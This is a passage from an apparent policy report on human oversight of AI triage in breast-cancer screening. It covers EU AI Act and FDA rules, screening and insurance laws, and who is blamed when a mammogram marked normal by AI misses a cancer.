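Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. This requirement suits triage well because it concerns the system as a whole. The programme could track the share of mammograms the AI closes each week and have radiologists read a random sample of the closed cases, although the article does not specify a sample size.

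Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 applies this particularly to systems that inform or recommend decisions that people then take, which is the override design. In the sorting design, the radiologist never sees some mammograms, so she can't rely too much on the system's output for them. The risk shifts to whoever sets the sorting threshold, who may take a year without complaints as proof that the threshold is safe.

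Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. For closed mammograms, they will probably look only at a monthly count, so they need to know how many cancers to expect among cases below the threshold.

The fourth duty is to let a person disregard, override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". The programme could give a radiologist a list of the 5,000 closed mammograms and a button to reopen any of them, but she would have no reason to reopen one woman's rather than another's. The power is more useful if she can override groups of cases, for example by sending every image from a new scanner to two readers.

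Finally, overseers must be able to stop the system safely. Switching off the software would double the readings the programme's radiologists have to do, from 10,000 to 20,000 a month. If the programme had cut its staff to match the lower figure, it would soon have a backlog, so it can stop the system safely only if enough radiologists are available to take over.

None of these duties requires a person to look at every case. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, EU law does bar deployers, with some exceptions, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Article 14 has no equivalent for medicine. It requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so for rule-out, a regulator could accept sampling or demand something close to full review.

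Article 14 also has a weakness when clinicians see every output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A software company can warn radiologists about the bias, but the hospital decides how many images they must read per hour. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not set a minimum time per case.

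### What counts as high-risk, and from when

Under the Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of how people use it or because it belongs to a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, which include triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's page of examples, *Essential Services*, includes AI that prioritises patients in an emergency department. It also includes software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening cases, much like the Danish cardiac arrest software described earlier.

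Annex III covers both designs in emergency care. A company can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a clinician to check the outputs, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). The guidelines it describes are a non-binding draft that the Commission put out for consultation until July 2026.

In some of its examples, the Commission treats sorting as consequential in itself. An AI that flags applications for sickness benefits is high-risk even if an official investigates every flagged case, because the flag determines who faces extra scrutiny and delay. The same reasoning would apply to a score that determines whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. But routine breast screening is not emergency care, so screening software will usually be high-risk by the other route, as a medical device that needs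 an outside assessment before sale.

The two routes now have different dates. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. An emergency triage tool that is also a medical device falls under both routes, according to Osborne Clarke, so its maker should probably plan for the earlier date.

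Many existing products may not have to comply even then. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a provider may keep selling a system lawfully on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. Medical AI changes often (Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM), so this exemption may not last long for some products. But a company could argue that moving a threshold does not change the design, even if it greatly changes which patients get a human reader.

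How the Act will treat medical devices is not settled either. The Omnibus took machinery out of the direct high-risk regime but left medical devices in it. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) said this was not the outcome the trade association had sought. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's duties it will limit for products whose own laws already give equal or better protection. The duties it may limit include those in Article 14.

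The Commission has proposed treating medical devices like machinery. Osborne Clarke says the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly. The European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements but wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

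Osborne Clarke warns that an organisation that changes what a tool is for may take on the developer's obligations. A screening programme would run that risk if it bought software certified to help radiologists and used it to close mammograms without a radiologist. ScreenPoint Medical says its European certification does not cover that use.

### The FDA's triage class

US device rules separate the two designs more clearly. The FDA (2020) first authorised triage and notification software in February 2018 and added the class to the federal code as 21 CFR 892.2080 in January 2020. This software can change the order in which clinicians read scans, but it can't remove a scan from the queue or mark a suspicious area. Under the rule, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, the standard of care remains the default for every case.

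The FDA's description of the product type also excludes software that passes on any findings from the image analysis beyond the triage or notification. The radiologist learns only that a scan may be urgent, so the alert is an attention signal in the sense used in the chess experiment.

The rule also requires the maker to show, before the product goes on sale, that triage is effective, for example that clinicians reach prioritised images sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as different scanner types or associated diseases, to estimate performance in each. The label must report the software's accuracy and describe situations in which it may fail.

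These requirements cover scans that move up the queue in much more detail than scans that move down. Scans that move down wait longer, as seen in the queueing models, but the rule does not explicitly require makers to measure that delay. A hospital would have to estimate it from the software's reported accuracy and the hospital's own workload.

Software that closed cases would fall outside this class and need a different authorisation, so a company can't turn notification software into rule-out software just by changing its settings. Such an authorisation is possible, because the FDA has authorised a program that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking each result.

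Triage software might face less review in future. In October 2025, a manufacturer asked the FDA to exempt some radiology AI, including triage software, from the usual review before sale, subject to added controls. In its comment on the petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accrediting the places that use AI could add safeguards that oversight of manufacturers and devices does not provide. Accreditation could be useful for triage because the delay depends partly on how busy each department is.

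### When the power to override replaces FDA review

Some software that advises clinicians needs no FDA review at all. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets it. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January 2026 version, software must meet four conditions to qualify:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart recordings.
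- It works from medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets her independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The condition on images excludes all the mammography software discussed so far from the exemption, in either design. But for software that works from patient records, the exemption depends heavily on whether clinicians can override it. If a program closes cases without a clinician, nobody can review the basis for its decisions, so it can't qualify.

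One of the FDA's examples is software that sorts patients with long-term back pain between ordinary treatment and referral to a surgical specialist. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on this software if a clinician reviews its recommendation. If the same software sorted patients with acute back pain after an injury, it would remain under FDA oversight, because these patients might need immediate treatment, which would leave the clinician no time to disagree with the recommendation.

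The guidance treats urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician can properly review a recommendation. It defines automation bias to include following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and it warns that the bias increases when people have to act fast. Software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient records and alerts staff therefore remains a device. The National Law Review notes that the FDA removed most of the wording that made urgent uses automatically fail the condition on supporting recommendations. The agency now considers urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation herself.

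Doctors need enough information, as well as enough time, to check software's advice. The FDA gives the example of software that reads a patient's records and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The decision is not urgent, and the makers trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. But the software does not adequately disclose which information it used, how the makers kept training and test data separate, or which factors most influenced the recommendation. Without these details, a doctor could not properly check the advice, so the FDA would regulate the software.

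That is a sensible test of whether a doctor could review the advice, but it doesn't measure whether she would catch an error. In the experiments described earlier, clinicians with time to think still accepted many wrong outputs, and explanations helped the intensive-care physicians little. According to the guidance, some developers may need usability testing, but developers aren't asked for the share of errors that clinicians catch or the share of correct outputs they reject. A program could remain exempt whether doctors caught 20% or 80% of its errors.

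### Laws that require a person to decide

Screening rules are often stricter than device law because they specify who reads the images. Germany's cancer screening directive requires two doctors to read each mammogram independently, so a programme there could not adopt rule-out simply by buying software certified for it. US mammography rules require only one qualified physician to interpret each examination, and she must have read at least 960 in the previous two years to stay qualified. The US rules therefore allow a programme to send some examinations to one reader and others to two.

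The UK has been cautious about AI in breast screening. After a review in 2021, the National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, did not recommend AI for reading mammograms in the national programme. In February 2025, the government announced EDITH, a trial of nearly 700,000 women, to test whether AI could allow one specialist to do a reading that now takes two. But NHS skin services can already use AI to discharge some patients without a dermatologist's review.

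EU data-protection law may also restrict rule-out. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses health data. Whether a letter reporting a normal mammogram has a "significant effect" is debatable. The letter changes little for a healthy woman but could delay treatment by two years for a woman with a tumour.

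Some US states require a clinician's judgement when a health insurer refuses to pay for care. Arizona's HB 2175 took effect in July 2026. According to Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to individually review any denial based on medical necessity, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. CureIS Healthcare, which produced the article, has a commercial interest in the subject because it works with health plans on this kind of problem.

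As Knight describes it, Arizona's law applies to denials but lets insurers automate other steps. This is itself a form of triage, because it reserves the doctor's attention for decisions that could deprive a patient of care. In cancer screening, the most dangerous automated decision is usually telling a woman she is healthy. A screening law based on the same principle would prohibit rule-out, because a person would have to read every mammogram that the AI marked as normal.

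Individual review can also become a formality. Knight describes reviewers at large insurers who check the most complex cases and approve the rest in batches, while the system records a name and a time for each case. If a medical director had to review 300 denials in an eight-hour day, she would have 96 seconds for each, including time to open the patient's records. Arizona's law prohibits approving a batch unread, but an insurer could follow the law's wording and still leave her too little time to disagree.

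AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance is high-risk under Annex III of the EU AI Act, but the European Commission says that AI for managing health insurance claims is not.

### What evidence the rules require

A power to intervene helps only if someone can tell when to use it, and with closed cases that depends on evidence about the whole group. The rules differ widely in how much of this evidence they require:

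| Rule | What a person can or must do in a single case | Evidence on accuracy or missed cases | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Can disregard or reverse an output | No set measure | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 72 | Not covered | Provider must state accuracy | Provider must collect and analyse performance data |
| FDA triage class | Clinicians still review every scan | Accuracy and effect on review times, before sale | No specific requirement in the class |
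| FDA decision-support exemption | Can review the basis and reject the advice | FDA recommends a summary of validation results | None under device law |
| US mammography rules | A physician must interpret every examination | Review of earlier images when a facility learns of a later cancer | Yearly audit of outcomes |
| Arizona's HB 2175, as Knight describes it | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial | None described | None described |

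The AI Act's monitoring duty in Article 72 may be the most important of these for triage, because it applies whether or not a clinician sees each case. The Omnibus lets the Commission limit some duties for medical devices, but not this one. However, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

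Providers will therefore have a lot of freedom in how they look for missed cases. The Act does not set a minimum number of reviews, so a provider could report that it found no missed cases after reviewing 300 closed mammograms or 6,000. As the earlier calculations showed, the smaller audit would be far weaker evidence. Providers also depend on hospitals for much of their data.

US mammography rules are unusual in requiring facilities to review earlier images when they learn of a later cancer. This review could reveal a tumour that a radiologist overlooked partly because of an AI. But a facility has to review only the cases it hears about, and it may never hear about a cancer that another hospital diagnosed. The yearly audit follows up positive results, which makes it better at finding false alarms than missed cancers.

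California's SB 1120, another law on insurance decisions, combines both approaches. It reserves decisions on medical necessity for a physician or other qualified professional, and it requires insurers to periodically review the performance and outcomes of their AI tools. In England, NICE's recommendation for DERM, the skin-lesion program, is conditional, and continued use depends on evidence about the patients the program assesses. This condition suits rule-out better than a right to override does.

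None of these rules sets a maximum miss rate for cases that an AI closes or limits how far a hospital may move a threshold without new evidence. In the Norwegian data described earlier, closing mammograms with scores up to 9 instead of up to 7 would have more than tripled the number of cancers missed. A radiologist could have the same legal power to reopen a case at either threshold.

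## Who is held responsible when each design fails

A woman gets a letter saying her screening mammogram is normal. Fourteen months later she finds a lump. Doctors go back to the old images and see a small tumour, which the AI had scored 4 out of 10. Who is held responsible for the missed cancer depends on how the screening programme used the AI.

Under an override design, two radiologists saw the mammogram and the AI's score, and both called the mammogram normal. Their names are in the record, so a lawyer can ask each of them how long she looked at the image and whether the low score reassured her.

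Under rule-out, nobody opened this woman's images or made a decision about her. The software closed her case because the programme had set its threshold at 7. The choice that mattered was that threshold, which might have been set two years earlier. The manufacturer may have recommended it, a screening board may have approved it, and a hospital may have kept it after buying a new scanner.

Responsibility is more awkward to assign when the AI reroutes cases. In a programme like MASAI, one radiologist would have read the mammogram and signed. Her name would be on the record, although the programme had removed the colleague who might have caught her mistake.

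*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes four kinds of responsibility: legal liability, the clinician's duty to act on outputs, the hospital's duty to choose and monitor its systems, and the vendor's duty to keep them accurate. The review found all four poorly specified. In one project it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed diagnoses.

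### The clinician as a crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is the best-known account of how the wrong person can be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator similarly absorbs the blame and protects the system, even if she had little control. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled a plane they rarely flew by hand at that altitude. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors.

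In *Clinician in the loop* (BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that asking clinicians to approve AI outputs moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. They describe an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless and possibly harmful procedure. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay in treatment if the AI was right.

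In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2026) makes the same criticism from a legal perspective. He writes that giving physicians final responsibility poorly reflects how modern medicine works, and that a growing body of research shows clinicians are badly prepared for that role.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and concludes that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising that someone will catch the faults. Green would put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He writes about government, but a hospital could apply the same test by measuring how many planted errors its radiologists catch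 before it counts their review as a safeguard.

The experiments described earlier support Green more in some settings than in others. Endoscopists missed most of the AI's errors, while intensive-care physicians stopped most of the dangerous doses. A hospital that relied on reviewers like the endoscopists could predict that they would miss most errors, so it would be unfair to treat each missed error as a personal lapse.

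The crumple-zone argument has a limit in screening, because a radiologist has the whole mammogram in front of her and reading it is her job with or without AI. If she would have missed the tumour unaided, the software didn't put her in an impossible position. Radiologists also use their right to overrule the AI. In MASAI's safety analysis, they cleared most of the women whom the AI had marked for recall by default.

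A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised by Duke Health, calls on organisations to build in four conditions from procurement to decommissioning: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. These conditions can help distinguish fair blame from unfair blame. Each is usually supplied by someone other than the radiologist. The manufacturer knows where the software fails, and the hospital sets the number of images per hour. If a radiologist missed a tumour because she had 20 seconds per mammogram and nobody had told her that the AI struggles with dense breasts, a good part of the responsibility belongs to those who set that pace and failed to warn her.

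### Control without seeing the case

Rule-out seems at first to fail any test of human control, since nobody looked. A philosophical theory called *meaningful human control* suggests otherwise. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set it out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with weapons and self-driving cars in mind. It has two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system's behaviour responds to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
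- *Tracing*: the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and her own responsibility for it.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a person to examine every case. Suppose a screening director sets the threshold at 7 after studying local data, knows roughly how many cancers will be missed at that threshold, and sends every mammogram from a new scanner to two readers until she has tested the software on that scanner's images. She meets the tracing condition even for a woman whose images she never saw. Her rule about scanners helps meet the tracking condition because it makes the system respond to a fact that affects safety.

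A clinician's signature doesn't guarantee either tracing or tracking. A radiologist who signs hundreds of reports a day and has never seen the software's error rates doesn't understand the system well enough to satisfy the tracing condition. The American care-management program failed the tracking condition because it responded to cost instead of need, even though doctors had the final say over many of the patients.

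The theory therefore doesn't favour either design. But it allows rule-out only if there is someone like the screening director, and a programme can easily run for years without one.

### Why patients may want a name

The usual reply to these critics is that a named clinician protects patients even if she misses many errors. She can explain what happened, and a professional body can investigate her, which gives her a reason to be careful. A committee that approved a threshold two years ago has usually moved on to other business, and each member can blame someone else.

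*Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of interviews and similar studies, found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be held responsible for an AI's mistakes, and that this made them distrust it. One patient said that the doctor is always responsible and that the AI is "just a tool". In a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, people worried that clinicians and the government would blame AI for their own mistakes.

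According to *From Assistance to Autonomy*, surveys show that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often point to developers and institutions. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to carry the legal responsibility and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

I would not rest much on the claim that triage leaves nobody answerable, because it runs together being at fault and being answerable.

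A rule-out programme can know in advance how many cancers it will miss, without knowing which women will have them. At the cancer rates PRAIM found among mammograms the software classified as normal, a programme that closed 60,000 such mammograms a year would send a false all-clear to between 8 and 14 women.

Even if nobody was careless in harming those women, somebody accepted that number in exchange for radiologists' time and can be asked to defend the decision. The defence is much stronger if the time went into finding other cancers than if the programme only cut its costs. In Córdoba, the time did go into finding other cancers, and the AI method found more overall despite those it missed by closing cases.

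### How the public assigns blame

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate how responsible the hospital was when care went wrong, and how likely they would be to complain and to take legal action.

In the first experiment, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, read about an error by an AI alone, by a physician alone or by the two together. On average, they rated the hospital's responsibility at 5.80 for AI alone, 5.10 for the physician with AI and 4.67 for the physician alone. Adding a physician removed about three-fifths of the extra blame the hospital received for an error by AI alone. Complaints and legal action followed the same pattern.

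The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for a physician and an AI to work together. Only the "interactive" form, in which the physician actively reviewed and interpreted the AI's findings, clearly helped the hospital. The responsibility score was 4.87, close to the 4.82 for a physician alone and well below the 5.59 for AI alone. The other two forms scored 5.38 and 5.68, and neither differed significantly from AI alone. In one of them, a radiologist checked only the areas the AI had flagged.

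Interactive review also reduced the likelihood of a complaint. The fall in legal action, from 4.62 to 4.09, was not statistically significant (p = .068), so the experiment doesn't show that thorough review protects a hospital from legal action.

In these results, people blamed the hospital when an AI acting alone made an error, and blamed it more heavily than for a human error. This counts against the fear that they would find nobody to blame. Children and young people gave a similar answer in *How I would like AI used for my imaging*, where 113 of 171 agreed that the hospital should be responsible for errors by an AI working autonomously. A court might assign responsibility differently.

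The experiments measured reactions to an error that had already happened, so they can't show whether interactive review would have prevented it. A hospital could make its physicians' involvement more visible and reduce complaints without catching any more errors. *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 Viewpoint in the Lancet, argues that human oversight of medical AI already works more as symbolic reassurance than as protection.

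### What mock jurors decide

Researchers at Brown University and their colleagues have studied the radiologist's own position. In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures below, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, show how many sided with the patient:

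| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and misses disease in 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of jurors siding with the patient rose by almost 17 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed, but did not change significantly when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein, the study's lead author, said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people may think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling jurors how often the AI's flags were wrong eliminated the increase in the bleed case but only reduced it in the cancer case.

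False-alarm rates in practice can be higher than the one in the experiment. In PRAIM, about ten of every eleven safety-net alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist sued over a rejected alert would want the jury to hear the system's false-alarm rate, so she depends on the hospital or manufacturer to have recorded it.

The penalty gives radiologists a reason to accept flags they believe are wrong. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected 1,156 safety-net alerts. If a woman whose alert was rejected later turned out to have cancer, she could point out that the AI had flagged her case. A needless recall carries much less legal risk. Baird, a co-author, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

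A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the order of work changes the verdict. In both versions, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, 74.7% of participants (106 of 142) sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when she had read it both before and after seeing the flag. Penn State describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, though these figures give 41%.

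The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. Committing to a view first may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer but should lower liability when the radiologist misses something.

Having physicians answer before they see the AI's output may not help the patient, who suffered the same injury in both versions. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, answering first did not protect physicians from a failing AI. A hospital that chose its workflow to please jurors could pay for the extra reading time and catch no more errors.

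In Germany, judges rather than jurors decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, presented the same case to 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. In the case, a patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and participants rated how reasonable the doctor had been from 1 to 7.

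When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who rejected it scored lower than those who accepted it in all three groups. The averages were 4.74 versus 5.45 among Americans and 5.31 versus 6.03 among German physicians. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it and those who rejected it scored about the same. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) earlier found the same pattern among Americans.

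The evidence for "about the same" is weaker for the physicians. Their uncertainty range included an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting the unusual advice, nearly as large as the gap for standard advice. The physicians also came from only four academic hospitals.

The jury experiments all used short written cases, and participants decided without hearing rival experts or deliberating with other jurors. Most real claims settle out of court, as Penn State notes, though lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind. None of the experiments tested rule-out, where there is no radiologist to sue, only the hospital and the manufacturer. Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the follow-up experiment, told AJMC he suspects software companies will be better able to shield themselves from liability.

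### Override in name only

Health insurers offer the clearest examples of clinicians who may sign decisions without judging the cases, as in the batch approvals described in the previous section. The best-known example is PxDx, a program that the American insurer Cigna used to compare diagnoses with a list of approved tests and treatments. PxDx followed fixed rules, and Cigna says it isn't AI, but Cigna's medical directors had the same formal power as a radiologist to reject an output.

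ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported, based on internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account and said that the program sped up payment and reviewed claims only after patients had received treatment. Patients then sued, alleging that the company had broken its duty to review claims individually.

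In a 2023 lawsuit, families alleged that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut short nursing care for elderly patients, and that the algorithm had an error rate of 90%. That figure is the share of denials reversed on appeal, but according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure can't show how many of the other denials were wrong. UnitedHealth has said that the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

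In 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This doesn't prove that an algorithm caused the rise or that the additional denials were wrong.

If the reported times are right, Cigna's process was rule-out in practice, with a doctor's name attached to each case. That is arguably worse than admitting that nobody reads the claims, because the insurer can point to 300,000 signatures and say that doctors decided, instead of having to defend its rules. *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 paper on medical responsibility, argues that regulators should not assign responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway.

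### What accountability would need under triage

For a programme that closes or reroutes cases, a *named owner of the threshold* is the equivalent of a clinician's signature. She would approve each change and record beforehand how many cancers she expected it to miss and what the programme would gain. For example, in the Norwegian data described earlier, closing cases with scores up to 7 instead of 5 would have missed six more of the 688 cancers.

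She could also become a crumple zone. If a board short of radiologists told her to raise the threshold and she had no power to refuse, she would take the blame in the board's place. The four conditions apply to her as much as to a radiologist: she needs the software's error data, time to study it, authority to refuse, and a working way to return cases to human readers.

The programme would also need a record of the routing for every woman, with the score, the software version, the threshold in force that day and the path her images took. Without it, nobody could tell whether a case was closed because of a threshold change or a technical fault. Suppose the woman with the tumour had a score of 6. If the threshold had been raised from 5 the month before, her case was closed because of that change, and the person responsible for the change has to explain it. If the threshold was still 5, the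 software should have sent her images to a radiologist, and the fault is technical.

*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* examines a similar system for prostate scans. The software clears only high-confidence cases and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Staff can also refer a case to the radiologist themselves, for example because the image is poor, and they document the reason. Those notes would show an investigator whether anyone had noticed a problem before a patient was harmed.

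Audits of unseen cases, of the size worked out earlier, let a programme compare the owner's prediction with what happened. If she expected 10 missed cancers a year and the audit estimate is 11, the programme knowingly accepted about that many. If the estimate is 40, something has gone wrong, and when she learned of it matters a great deal.

A route of appeal is harder to design for screening than for insurance. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay knows that she has lost something, whereas a woman with a false all-clear has no reason to object until she has symptoms. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to question an AI-mediated recommendation and obtain human review, and that a right to refuse AI means little without a reasonable alternative. In screening, the results letter would have to tell a woman that no person had read her mammogram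 and how to request a human reading.

This need not add much work. In the earlier example, a programme closes 5,000 mammograms a month and saves 10,000 readings. If one woman in 20 asked for radiologists to read her mammogram, they would do 500 of those readings after all, or 5%. But the women who asked might not be those at greatest risk, and confident patients with time to write letters would probably be overrepresented.

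Patients also need a way to appeal after a diagnosis, when a second reading can no longer help. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says that patients should be able to find out who is answerable, understand the reasons for a decision and obtain a remedy for avoidable harm. For a woman whose case fell below a carefully chosen threshold, proving negligence could be almost impossible. *Diffused responsibility*, a 2022 paper on AI that supports clinical decisions, suggests *risk pooling*, in which the parties share the financial burden according to the degree of risk. A screening programme could use such a pool to compensate her without first establishing fault.
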